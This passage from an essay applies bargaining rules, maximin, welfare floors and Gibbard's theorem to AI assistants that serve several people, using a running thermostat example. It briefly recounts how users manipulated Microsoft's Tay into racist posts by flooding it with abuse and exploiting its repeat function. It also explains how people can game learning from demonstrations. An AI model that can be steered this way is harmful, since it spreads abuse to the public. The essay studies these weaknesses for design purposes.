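- Nash's rule maximizes the product of the gains, $(x_1 - d_1) \times \dots \times (x_N - d_N)$, over policies that leave nobody below the disagreement point.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule maximizes the smallest value of $(x_i - d_i)/(a_i - d_i)$, where $a_i$ is the most that person *i* could get from any policy that leaves nobody below the disagreement point.
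- The maximin rule maximizes the smallest gain, $x_i - d_i$. It is the egalitarian rule from the thermostat example, applied to gains over disagreement.

The assistant picks X under the sum, Y under Nash's rule and Z under maximin. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, its choice depends on how close each person comes to their best possible result, which is 10 for Ruth and 4.5 for Omar. If the assistant can randomize, it picks X with about 27% probability and Y otherwise. This gives Ruth 7.08 and Omar 3.19 on average, about 71% of the best result for each. If it can't randomize, it picks Y.

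Now multiply Omar's utilities by four, which changes none of his choices:

| Rule | Original utilities | Omar's utilities times four |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | X | Z |
| Nash | Y | Y |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 27% X, 73% Y | 27% X, 73% Y |
| Maximin | Z | Y |

If randomization is allowed, maximin would mix X and Y five to three in the last column, which gives both people 8.5. The sum and maximin both depend on how Omar's scale compares with Ruth's, but the other two rules don't.

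### Where the product comes from

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived his rule from four conditions. The solution must be Pareto-optimal. If the problem is symmetric between the two people, they must gain equally. Rescaling someone's utilities must not change the policy chosen, and neither must removing options that weren't chosen.

The proof begins by dividing Ruth's utilities by 6 and Omar's by 4. Y becomes (1, 1), X becomes about (1.67, 0.25) and Z becomes (0.75, 1.125). The totals for X and Z are about 1.92 and 1.88, both below 2. If Ruth and Omar could have any pair of utilities with a total of at most 2, the problem would be symmetric, so its solution would have to be (1, 1). If we then remove every option except X, Y, Z and their mixtures, (1, 1) is still available, so it must remain the solution. Undoing the rescaling gives Y as the solution to the original problem.

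The proof also shows that Nash's choice maximizes a weighted sum in which each person's weight is one divided by their gain at the solution. Here Ruth's weight is 1/6 and Omar's is 1/4, so X scores 1.92, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1.88. If Omar's utilities are four times as large, his weight falls to 1/16 and the change of scale cancels out.

Bargaining is therefore one way to choose the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. The weights depend on which options are available, so an assistant that bargains separately over each decision will not maximize any fixed weighted sum. But if Ruth and Omar bargain once, over the assistant's whole future policy, the assistant can keep the resulting weights permanently. As long as Ruth and Omar agree about the facts, it then satisfies Harsanyi's conditions in each later decision.

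In effect, Nash's rule compares percentage changes. Moving from Y to X would raise Ruth's gain by 67% but cut Omar's by 75%, so the rule selects Y. Nash illustrates this with two people, Bill and Jack, who barter nine objects. Bill values his ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so a rule that maximized the total would leave it with Bill. Nash's solution gives it to Jack, because that raises Jack's gain by 25%, from 4 to 5, and lowers Bill's by 14%, from 14 to 12.

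One argument for the rule is that it predicts what people would negotiate without an arbitrator. In a standard model that Kıbrıs describes, two people take turns proposing how to divide something, and the outcome approaches Nash's solution as they become more patient. This gives Ruth and Omar a reason to accept the rule, but it doesn't make the result fair, because negotiators can do well for reasons that deserve no reward.

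Nash's rule favors bolder bargainers. In Kıbrıs's running example, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff that the country wants high and the Union wants low. If both sides' utilities are linear in the tariff, Nash's rule sets it at half the maximum. If the country is more cautious about gambles, with a utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the rule sets it at a third of the maximum. The country gets a worse deal because of its attitude to risk, even though the agreed tariff involves no risk, so it would do better to hide its caution.

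The symmetry condition is also a choice. Without it, the other conditions allow each principal's gain to be raised to an exponent that represents their bargaining power, so the designer again has to choose an exponent for each one. Equal exponents seem natural for two housemates, but less so if Omar represents a family of five.

### A new option that hurts Omar

The condition about disappearing options is the most controversial. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces it with monotonicity, the condition that a person must not end up with less when new options appear and everyone else's best possible result stays the same.

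Nash's rule violates this condition. Suppose the assistant learns a fourth policy, W, which gives Ruth 10 and Omar 3. W is as good as X for Ruth and better for Omar, and the best result available to each person is still 10 for Ruth and 4.5 for Omar. But W's product is 30, so Nash's rule moves from Y to W, and Omar's utility falls from 4 to 3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, if it can randomize, raises Ruth's utility from about 7.1 to 7.9 and Omar's from 3.2 to 3.5.

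The drawback of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is that unused options can affect the outcome. If Z disappears, Omar's best possible result falls from 4.5 to 4, and his utility under the rule falls from 3.19 to 2.96, even though the rule never used Z. Range normalization has a similar weakness, since it also measures people against their best option. For an assistant that keeps learning new policies, the monotonicity condition seems more important than ignoring unused options, because without it an improvement in the assistant can leave one of its principals worse off.

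The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each person the same share of their best result, while maximin tends toward equal gains. These two kinds of equality usually conflict, and neither is obviously the right one. In Manski's medical example, a treatment works better for some groups than for others, so treating all groups at the same rate produces unequal health.

### Threats and the disagreement point

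In Kıbrıs's model, any person can force disagreement by refusing every proposal. A better alternative to agreement is therefore valuable even to a person who never uses it. If Omar could buy his own simple assistant that was worth 3 to him, he would refuse X, and he would gain only 1 from Y and 1.5 from Z. The product of the gains would be 6 for Y and 6.75 for Z, so Nash's rule would pick Z.

People can also gain by making disagreement worse. Suppose Ruth announces that, without a deal, she will disable the heating. This would cost her 1 and Omar 8, so the disagreement point moves to (−1, −8). The products become:

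| | Ruth's gain | Omar's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11 | 9 | 99 |
| Y | 7 | 12 | 84 |
| Z | 5.5 | 12.5 | 68.75 |

Nash's rule now picks X. If Omar believes the threat, Ruth gets 10 instead of 6 without having to carry it out. The other rules that use the disagreement point are vulnerable too. The Kalai-Smorodinsky mixture goes from 27% X to 54%, and maximin moves from Z to X if it can't randomize. The sum rule's choice doesn't change, and neither would the choice of a maximin rule that used people's utilities instead of their gains.

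Nash excluded such threats in 1950 by considering only cases where neither person can affect the other without consent. That assumption suits two traders better than two people who live together. A designer can defend against threats by defining the disagreement outcome as something no principal controls, such as what each would get if the assistant chose at random. But this differs from what Ruth and Omar would get if they refused to share, so one of them may prefer to walk away. Choosing the disagreement outcome also has the same effect as choosing weights, and it is harder to notice.

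### When nothing helps someone much

*Measure of Morality* (Wei, 2026) asks whether a doctor should give priority to the worst-off patient even if the medicine hardly works on that patient. Maximin always gives the worst-off this priority. If a third housemate, Vera, gets 0.3 from X and 0.2 from either Y or Z, her gain is the smallest under every policy, so maximin picks X based on her gains alone. Compared with Z, X raises Vera's utility by 0.1 and lowers Omar's by 3.5.

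Nash's rule still selects Y, because the products are 3 for X, 4.8 for Y and 4.05 for Z. But it would switch to X if Vera got 0.3 from X and only 0.03 from either Y or Z, since her gain would then be ten times as large under X. The rule ignores the fact that 0.3 is still very little. Multiplying all of her utilities by a hundred, so that she had more at stake than anyone else, wouldn't change the choice either, because the rule doesn't compare utilities between people. An assistant that knows Vera barely cares should use that knowledge, and Nash's rule doesn't.

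If every policy leaves Vera at her disagreement point, all the products are zero and the rule can't rank the policies. The designer then has to leave her out of the product.

Plain maximin can also give no weight to large gains. Wei compares two groups of four people, with utilities of (10, 10, 10, 1) and (10, 1, 1, 1), and suggests that there is something especially bad about the first, where one person bears all of the disadvantage. Maximin rates the two as equal because the lowest utility in both is 1, even though moving from the second to the first makes two people much better off and nobody worse off. A common fix is to break ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

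### Large groups

The rules differ more as the group grows. Suppose a policy gives 999 people a utility of 5 and one person a utility of 1, and disagreement gives everyone 0. The assistant could raise the last person's utility to 5 by reducing everyone else's by the same percentage. The largest reduction allowed depends on the rule.

| Rule | Largest cut for each of the other 999 |
|---|---|
| Sum | 0.08% |
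| Nash | 0.16% |
| Maximin | 80% |

Nash's rule is very close to the sum here, though it is often described as a compromise between the sum and maximin. It strongly protects a lone person only when that person's gain is close to zero, whereas maximin lets one person's preferences determine the choice for a thousand people.

Unanimity also becomes unrealistic as groups grow. Two housemates can each refuse a deal, but if each of a million users could force disagreement, someone probably would. Nash's rule needs a policy that leaves everyone better off than disagreement, and some groups have no such policy.

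### One decision or many

In the two-day thermostat example, it mattered whether the assistant applied the egalitarian rule to each day or to the total. The same is true of Nash's rule.

Suppose Monday's choice is between (9, 1) and (4, 4), with Ruth's utility first and Omar's second, and Tuesday's is between (1, 9) and (4, 4). Applied to each day separately, Nash's rule picks (4, 4) both times, because 4 × 4 is more than 9 × 1, and Ruth and Omar each end up with 8. Applied to both days together, it picks (9, 1) on Monday and (1, 9) on Tuesday, and each ends up with 10.

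Looking at the total is clearly better if the assistant can foresee Tuesday and both people can rely on it. But Omar takes a risk, because if Ruth moves out on Monday night, he has 1 and she has 9. Fairness in each decision is safer when people come and go, or when the assistant forgets what it did for whom.

When the choice repeats daily, the assistant can also follow X on 27 days out of 100 and Y on the rest, instead of randomizing once between them. Ruth and Omar then get their Kalai-Smorodinsky shares for certain, which avoids the objection that a lottery treats people equally only before the draw.

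### The worst-off group of raters

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of maximin to training language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally fits one reward function to everyone's ratings, which averages their preferences and favors the larger group. The MaxMin-RLHF method first groups raters by assigning each one to whichever of several reward functions best explains that rater's choices, refitting each function to its assigned raters, and repeating until the groups stop changing. In each round of training, it then finds the group that the current model serves worst, according to that group's reward function, and adjusts the model in that group's favor. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

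In a small test with GPT-2, a 2019 language model, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward function produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin method produced reviews that were positive and short. Compromise is easy in this case because one review can satisfy both groups.

Chakraborty and colleagues also measured how well a single reward function fitted to everyone predicts a minority's choices. With two equally large groups, the function predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

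They then trained a larger model, Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 to simulate the raters and judge the results on 50 prompts. On one pair of groups, the maximin model's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A model trained on a single reward function, learned from data with a ten-to-one majority, scored 55% and 45%. However, the maximin method had learned from two groups of equal size. When the single reward function was also learned from equal groups, the model scored 56% and 52%, so the maximin model's advantage was smaller.

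The method also has to compare the groups' utility levels to decide which group is worst off. Raters' choices don't reveal those levels, so which group it protects can depend on an arbitrary constant in one group's reward function.

### Floors under the sum

A designer can also keep the sum as the objective and require that nobody fall below some minimum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for models that choose between pairs of options.

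They describe each option by a list of features, such as how detailed or how warm an answer is, and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of these features. For a pair of options *z*, let $\alpha_z$ be the list of differences between the first option's features and the second's, and let $p_z$ be the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact vector is

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z \left(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

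where the average is over the choices the model will face in use. The vector measures how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss would. To get a person's welfare, multiply each entry by the weight that person puts on the feature and add up the results.

For example, suppose a model's impact is 0.3 for detail and −0.1 for warmth. If Ruth's weights are 2 and 1, her welfare is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If Omar's weights are −1 and 2, his welfare is −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5, so he would be better off with a model that chose at random.

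The possible impact vectors form a convex region with flat sides, and everyone's welfare is linear in the vector, so the supporting-line argument applies. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best policy with floors also maximizes a weighted sum without floors, in which some people's weights are higher. A person's original weight *w* becomes *w* + η, where η is zero for anyone above their floor and can be positive only for someone exactly at it.

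Among the policies X, Y and Z, X has the largest sum when both weights are 1, and it gives Omar 1. If his floor is 2, the assistant mixes X and Y two to one, which gives Ruth 8.67 and Omar 2. The same mixture maximizes a weighted sum in which Omar's weight is 4/3, so η is 1/3, which is also how much the total falls when the floor rises by one unit. Once the floor passes 4, the assistant has to mix Y and Z. Omar's weight is then 3, and each further unit lowers the total by 2. The highest floor the assistant can guarantee to both people is 4.5, where it chooses Z, the maximin policy. By moving the floor, a designer can choose any point between the sum and maximin and see how much it lowers the total.

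Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest four levels for the floor:

- zero, so that nobody does worse than with random choices
- what each person would get from a rule that makes honesty pay
- a loss of at most some percentage of the most that person could gain
- the highest minimum that the model can guarantee to everyone, as under maximin

The zero and percentage floors have the advantage of not requiring comparisons between people. For example, multiplying Omar's weights by four can't move his welfare from below zero to above it. But the sum that the model maximizes above the floors still depends on each person's scale.

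One study estimated how welfare floors would affect real people, using the choices of 2,387 annotators from a five-country collection of more than 200,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. It estimated the weight each annotator gave to 15 features, then computed the best impact vector under each rule. The results are calculations, since no new models were trained. Maximizing the sum of welfare left some annotators worse off than random choices would, as did ordinary training on pooled feedback. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose.

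Most of that loss came from enforcing the floors for a small number of people. If one of them left the group, everyone else benefited. For example, suppose two people put exactly opposite weights on every feature, so that whatever one gains the other loses. A floor of zero for both forces the model to give each of them exactly zero. It can then serve the others only in ways that leave these two unaffected, so one unusual annotator can restrict what the model does for thousands of people.

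Those people are harder to identify. When Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how each annotator's participation affected the others from two random halves of the data, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. Even if it were fair to lower the floor for a few people whose participation leaves the others worse off, a designer might pick the wrong ones.

The floors also apply to a person's average welfare over all the choices the model will make. Omar could be well above his floor because the model answers his everyday questions well, and still do badly in the decision that matters most to him. If his utilities reflect the stakes, that decision counts for more in his average, but enough small gains can still outweigh it. A floor for each kind of decision would prevent this but would lower total welfare further.

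## Why people misstate their preferences, and Gibbard's theorem

Weighted sums, Nash's product and welfare floors all take people's utilities as inputs. People can gain by supplying false ones, as Ruth's exaggerated claims about A showed. The simplest case is an assistant that takes an average.

Suppose Omar, Vera and Ruth each control the heating for one day, and after that the assistant runs it each day for the average of the hours they chose. Omar would like 6 hours a day, Vera 4 and Ruth 2. If they all demonstrate what they want, the assistant runs the heating for 4 hours a day. But if Omar runs it for 12 hours on his day, the average becomes (12 + 4 + 2)/3 = 6, which is what he wants.

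Once Omar shows 12 hours, Vera and Ruth each do best by leaving the heating off. Omar then has to show 18 hours to get the 6 he wants, and the others can't lower the average any further, because nobody can heat for less than zero hours. If the boiler could run for at most 12 hours a day, the demonstrations would end up at 12, 0 and 0 hours, for an average of 4. The outcome depends on how far each person can exaggerate. An assistant that sees demonstrations of 18, 0 and 0 hours also can't tell that Vera wants twice as much heating as Ruth.

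### Computing a misleading demonstration

In their December 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues show that a common method of learning from demonstrations has the same weakness. The assistant summarizes each demonstration τ by its feature counts φ(τ), such as the number of rounds the person spent in each kind of area. It assumes that reward is a sum of these counts weighted by θ, and that people choose a demonstration with probability proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot \phi(\tau)}$. It then pools everyone's demonstrations and finds the single θ that makes them most probable.

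If the demonstrations contain more of some feature than the model predicts, raising that feature's weight makes them more probable, and if they contain less, lowering the weight does. At the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable, the predicted feature counts therefore equal the average counts in the demonstrations. The assistant is again matching an average, but of several numbers at once.

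Person *i* wants that average to equal $\bar\phi_i$, the expected feature counts of the behavior that is best for her. Her strategic demonstration is therefore

$$\tau_i^* = \arg\min_{\tau_i} \left\| \phi(\tau_i) - \Big( N \bar\phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \phi(\tau_j) \Big) \right\|^2$$

For Omar, the part in parentheses is 3 × 6 − (4 + 2) = 12. With several features, the formula may require more rounds in an area than the demonstration has, or a negative number of rounds. The person demonstrating then gets as close to that number as she can. As a result, she acts as if she liked or disliked things more than she does.

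With four possible moves in each of 40 rounds, there are about 10^24 possible demonstrations, which is far too many to try. Fickinger and colleagues instead solve for the probability that the person is in a given state and takes a given action in a given round. On a grid of 30 squares, there are only 30 × 4 × 40 = 4,800 of these unknowns. Expected feature counts are weighted sums of these probabilities, so the squared distance has no false minima where a solver could get stuck. The constraints, which require the probability of being in a square to equal the total probability of arriving there from the round before, are also linear. Standard methods solve such a least-squares problem in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

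The December paper presents the result as the person's best response, but in July Fickinger and colleagues had described a similar solver as a heuristic that gives approximate answers. Their caution seems right. When the target is out of reach, the closest demonstration isn't always the most useful one, because squared distance counts a miss on a feature the person doesn't care about as much as a miss on one they do. The solution may also be a mixture of several paths, which a single demonstration can't show.

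They tested the July solver on a 5-by-6 grid with three features and 40 rounds. Two simulated humans each gave one demonstration. The second human's weights on the three features were 0.9, 1 and 0, and the solver knew what the first human had demonstrated. When the first human cared only about the first feature, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first human cared only about the third feature, the solver found a misleading demonstration that served the second human better. This is probably because the second human valued the first feature almost as much as her favorite, so she lost little if the outcome favored someone who cared only about that feature, whereas the third feature was worth nothing to her. One successful manipulation proves that the method isn't strategyproof, but two cases can't show how often people would gain by misleading it.

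The December solver found its answers very quickly, so computational difficulty gives no protection against manipulation here. Researchers who study voting have sometimes hoped for such protection. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) concerns systems where finding the winner is easy but working out how to change it can be hard, even for a small group. Even where the best possible lie is hard to find, people don't need it. If Omar had shown 8 hours instead of 6, without calculating anything, the average would have risen from 4 hours to 4.67.

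### Microsoft's Tay

Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and that learned from its conversations with users. Within a day, it was posting racist and sexist messages and, as Ingram (2016) reported, denying the Holocaust.

In Fickinger and colleagues' reading, Tay's users knew they could manipulate it. They wanted entertainment, while Microsoft wanted Tay to imitate a normal person. The users also disagreed among themselves, and pranksters pulled Tay in their direction by sending extreme messages in large numbers. Fickinger and colleagues treat the extreme messages as exaggeration meant to shift a compromise, as when Omar shows 12 hours.

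Tay is good evidence that people will feed a learning system whatever gets the result they want, but much weaker evidence that they exaggerate their preferences. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a post on the message board 4chan encouraged users to flood Tay with abuse, and they exploited a function that made it repeat whatever they typed. Repeating a sentence on command involves no compromise between users. Tay also learned some of the language and used it unprompted, which fits Fickinger and colleagues' reading better. But if the pranksters wanted an offensive chatbot, their messages honestly demonstrated that preference.

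A strategyproof rule would not have solved that problem. If Tay had imitated one randomly chosen user at a time, nobody would have gained by exaggerating, but Tay would still have been racist whenever it imitated a prankster. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* describes the episode as a series of design flaws, which explains more of what happened.

### A vote among three settings

The assistant could hold a vote instead of matching an average. Suppose five people share the thermostat. Ruth likes A best, then B, then C. Two of the others like B best, and two like C best. Each person votes for one setting, and ties go to the warmest of the tied settings. If everyone votes for their favorite, B and C get two votes each and C wins. If Ruth votes for B instead, B wins with three votes, and her utility is 0.4 instead of 0.

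Her best vote depends on how the others vote. If two of them voted for A and two for C, she should vote for A. She has no vote that is best in every case, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

People can also manipulate the Borda rule, which gives an option a point each time someone ranks it above another. Suppose only Ruth and Vera vote, and Vera's order is B, A, C. A and B tie at three points, and B wins because it is warmer. If Ruth falsely ranks B last, B falls to two points and A wins. If Vera also lies, ranking A last, all three settings tie at two points and the winner is C, the setting both voters like least. Training a chatbot on pooled comparisons can amount to using the Borda rule, so, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains, the people who supply the comparisons can also gain by misreporting.

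### Gibbard's theorem without chance

A cleverer voting rule can't solve the problem, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973). His theorem is about game forms, which specify what each person can do and which outcome follows from each combination of actions, but not how much anyone likes the outcomes. Suppose a game form has at least three possible outcomes and doesn't use chance. If everyone, whatever their utilities, has a strategy that is best no matter what the others do, then one person is a dictator who can always get their favorite outcome.

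Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the version for ranked ballots, now called the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Gibbard's version matters more for an assistant because it allows any kind of action, including rankings, lists of utilities, conversations and demonstrations. The assistant therefore can't avoid the theorem by asking people for more detailed reports.

A case with two people shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a strategyproof rule doesn't use chance, can produce A, B or C, and gives Ruth and Omar their favorite when they report the same one. Once Omar has made his report, Ruth has a menu, which is the set of settings she can get by varying hers. Honesty is best for her only if the rule always gives her the setting she likes best on the menu. The menu must include Omar's reported favorite, because she could get it by reporting it as her own.

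Suppose Omar's true order is C, B, A, and reporting it gives Ruth a menu of C and A. If Ruth likes B best and C least, she chooses A, which is Omar's worst setting. If he had falsely put B first, B would have been on her menu and she would have chosen it. Omar prefers B to A, so he gains by lying, and no strategyproof rule can produce this menu. Similar arguments rule out a menu of B and C, and also any rule that gives Ruth a full menu after some reports but only Omar's favorite after others. Ruth's menu must therefore either always contain only Omar's favorite, which makes him the dictator, or always contain every setting, which makes her the dictator.

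An assistant that produces a complete ranking instead of a single choice faces a similar problem. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves that with five or more options and an even number of voters, no strategyproof ranking rule both treats all voters equally and respects unanimous preferences between two options. The same is true with four options when the number of voters is a multiple of four. The proof relies on a computer search for its base cases.

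### What chance adds

Gibbard extended the theorem to lotteries, for ranked ballots in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) and for any game form with finitely many strategies in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978). Every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules of two kinds:

- a unilateral rule, under which only one person can affect the outcome
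- a duple rule, under which the outcome is always one of two fixed options

In other words, the assistant draws a rule with probabilities set in advance and then applies it.

When Ruth swaps B and C, which are next to each other on her ranked ballot, a strategyproof rule can only move probability between B and C. If the swap changed A's probability, a person who cared a lot about A and hardly at all about B versus C would sometimes misreport the order of B and C. By Gibbard's theorem, the amount of probability moved is the sum of a part from the unilateral rules, which depends only on Ruth's own ballot, and a part from the duple rules, which depends only on how everyone ranks B against C.

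Gibbard gives simple examples that he calls unattractive. In one, the assistant draws a ballot from a hat and picks that person's favorite. In another, it draws two options from a hat and holds a majority vote between them. With Ruth and Omar's original utilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), and a coin toss to break ties, the results are:

| Rule | Chances of A, B and C | Expected utility for each person |
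|---|---|---|
| Pick the setting with the highest total | 0, 1, 0 | 0.4 |
| Draw a person, who decides | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0.3 |
| Draw two settings, then vote | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 |

Drawing a person never leads to B, because B is nobody's favorite. Drawing two settings sometimes does, but if Ruth and Omar both liked B best, they would still get A or C whenever the draw left B out. Gibbard proves that, with ranked ballots and at least three options, a strategyproof rule must be a lottery over dictators if it never picks an option that everyone likes less than another. If we also require that people never all prefer some other lottery to the one they get, the rule must have a single fixed dictator.

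*The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) finds that choosing a dictator at random is the best strategyproof method for giving people their favorite options, while a majority vote between two randomly chosen options is best for avoiding their least favorites.

Unilateral rules can be more useful than these examples suggest when people can report more than rankings. Suppose the assistant picks Ruth or Omar at random and offers that person a choice between B for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of their favorite and a 40% chance of their least favorite. Ruth chooses B, because the lottery is worth only 0.36 to her. If her utilities were (0.9, 0.1, 0), the lottery would be worth 0.54 to her and she would choose it. Her choice shows the assistant whether she values the compromise highly, and she has no reason to lie. With either set of utilities for Ruth, and the mirror image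 for Omar, the rule achieves the highest possible total utility. But if both of them strongly preferred A, they would get C 40% of the time.

Gibbard also notes an exception for people who are indifferent between options. For example, a rule could always give Ruth her favorite and let Omar choose among her favorites when several tie. This rule is strategyproof, but it isn't a lottery over unilateral and duple rules, because Omar sometimes has influence and the outcome can be any of the options. It would help in a household where people don't care about most of each other's decisions, but it gives Omar no say in a dispute where Ruth has a preference.

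### From votes to demonstrations

Fickinger and colleagues apply the 1978 theorem by treating each possible demonstration as a strategy and each course of action by the assistant as an outcome. There are finitely many of each when the world has finitely many states and actions and the game has a fixed length. They assume here that β, the weight on the demonstration itself, is zero. It would follow that an assistant can learn from several people in a strategyproof way only by picking one person at random to choose from a menu of lotteries over its behavior, or by limiting itself to two courses of action.

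The theorem has several premises, and a designer can try to escape it by giving up any of them:

- People can have any preferences over the outcomes.
- Nobody pays or receives money.
- The assistant makes a single decision.
- Honesty must be best even for a person who knows exactly what the others will do.
- A report has no cost apart from its effect on the decision.

### Restricted preferences

When the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their ideal on either side, the assistant can use the middle demonstration instead of the average. In the heating example, the middle of 6, 4 and 2 is 4, and it stays at 4 if Omar shows 12. Fickinger and colleagues reject this method because real tasks often have several separate good solutions. For example, someone might like a room hot for yoga or cool for sleeping but dislike anything in between.

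But their own model restricts preferences in another way, because it adds up rewards round by round. Suppose an assistant for three housemates has to set the kitchen and then the bedroom to warm or cool, and each person's total reward is the sum of their rewards in the two rooms. The assistant watches each of them set both rooms, then follows the majority in each room. This rule has four possible outcomes and no dictator, yet nobody gains by demonstrating a setting they don't want, because doing so can only hurt them in that room and has no effect in the other.

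This rule is consistent with Gibbard's theorem, which also covers people who want a warm bedroom only if the kitchen is cool. But the rule shows that the theorem doesn't apply to every case of learning from demonstrations in Fickinger and colleagues' model, so their conclusion is too strong. The theorem applies in full when the assistant makes one choice among three or more options, such as when it sets a single thermostat.

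Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a more general version of this escape. In their model, where utility is a weighted sum of features, a separate vote on each pair of options is strategyproof, provided that an extra vote for an option never makes the model less likely to choose it. But votes don't reflect how much people care. Drawing a dictator at random is a special case, and they prove that it can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest achievable total utility. This happens when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find that pattern in data on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, where the loss was limited.

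### Payments

If payments are possible, the assistant can charge people for the effect of their reports on others. The best-known method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each person pays the amount by which their presence lowers everyone else's total utility.

Suppose settings A, B and C are worth $6, $4 and $0 to Ruth, and $0, $4 and $6 to Omar. If both report honestly, B has the highest total. Without Ruth, Omar would have gotten C, so her presence costs him $2. She pays that $2 and comes out $2 ahead. If she instead claims that A is worth $10 to her and the other settings nothing, A wins. Omar then loses $6, so Ruth has to pay $6 for a setting worth $6 to her and gains nothing.

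This works because Ruth's utility minus her payment equals the group's total utility minus an amount she can't influence. Payments thus give her the same goal as the assistant, which restores the main advantage of the one-human game. But they require everyone's utilities to be measurable in money, which favors people who can pay more. The assistant also has to do something with the money, and if it gave Ruth's payment to Omar, he could increase the payment by exaggerating how much he prefers C to B. Fickinger and colleagues leave payments out of their model, which seems reasonable for a shared household assistant.

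### Several decisions

Making several decisions doesn't by itself remove the problem. We can treat a whole week of thermostat settings as one outcome, and if people can have any preferences over whole weeks, Gibbard's theorem applies to the week. But with several decisions, the assistant can make people choose between things they want.

For example, Ruth works from home on Monday and Omar on Tuesday. The assistant will let each of them control the thermostat on one of those days. It asks them which day they prefer and tosses a coin if they name the same one. Both do best by answering honestly, and each gets the day that matters more to them. The rule has only two outcomes, so it is consistent with Gibbard's theorem. It uses some information about how much people care without rewarding exaggeration, but it doesn't account for the fact that Ruth may care more than Omar about both days.

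### Not knowing what others will do

Omar calculated his 12 hours from the other demonstrations, but a rough guess would have been almost as good. To minimize the average squared distance from his ideal, he should show 18 hours minus his best estimate of the others' total. If he estimates 6 and the total turns out to be 9, the assistant heats for 7 hours, only one more than he wants. In a vote, not knowing what others will do is a stronger deterrent to misstating preferences. Ruth's false vote for B helps her if B and C are close, but it can hurt her if A had a chance of winning.

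A designer could therefore settle for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in which honesty is best on average, given what each person believes about the others, but would then have to know those beliefs. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) finds that limits like Gibbard's persist even if voters believe only that the others' preferences are independent draws from the same distribution.

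### Reports that cost something

Gibbard's theorem assumes that people care only about the final outcome. That fits a ballot, where the box Ruth ticks matters to her only through its effect on the result, but a demonstration can also affect the person giving it. To show the assistant 12 hours of heating, Omar has to spend a day in a home heated for twice as long as he likes. If he cares enough about that day compared with what the assistant does later, he will demonstrate 6 hours, even though he knows that exaggerating would get him a better result later.

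## Honesty through demonstrations that matter to the demonstrator

In their December 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues rely on the cost of a misleading demonstration to keep people honest. They call a way of learning preferences "collegial" if the humans obtain a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. The payoff of human *i* is the one defined earlier:

$$U_i = \beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[R_i(g(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N))\right]$$

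Gibbard's theorem applies when the demonstration weight β is zero. If β is large enough, the first term outweighs anything a person could gain by misleading the assistant.

### How large β has to be

Suppose first that a demonstration is a single choice and that all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. If Ruth demonstrates anything but her favorite, the first term falls by at least β, because the next-best option is worth at least 1 less to her. The second term can rise by at most M, which happens if her lie moves the assistant's choice from an option worth 0 to her to one worth M. So if β is greater than M, lying always lowers her total, whatever the others do and whatever rule *g* the assistant uses. Fickinger and colleagues conclude that every rule is then strategyproof, including rules with no dictator and more than two possible outcomes.

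If rewards can be any numbers between 0 and M, how much a demonstrator loses by lying depends on the gap between the best and second-best options. If δ is the smallest such gap, a lie reduces the demonstrator's reward by at least βδ, so honesty is best if β is greater than M/δ. With Ruth's utilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0), M is 0.6 and δ is 0.2, so β has to be above 3. If every day counts equally, that means more than three days of demonstrations for each day of assistance. If her utilities were (0.5, 0.49, 0.01), β would have to be above 50.

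The second case is less worrying than it looks, because Ruth can gain at most M by lying, whatever β is. She will therefore never demonstrate an option worth more than M/β less to her than her favorite. With β = 10 and M = 0.5, this limit is 0.05. She might still demonstrate B when A is worth 0.01 more to her, but that misstates her preferences only slightly.

If A and B are both worth exactly 0.5 to Ruth, she loses nothing by demonstrating either one, and in a vote she will pick whichever has the better chance of beating C. Her best choice then depends on the other people at every value of β. The argument therefore shows only that people will demonstrate one of their favorites. Many real tasks have several equally good solutions, so people still have some room to choose strategically among them.

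### Demonstrations that last many rounds

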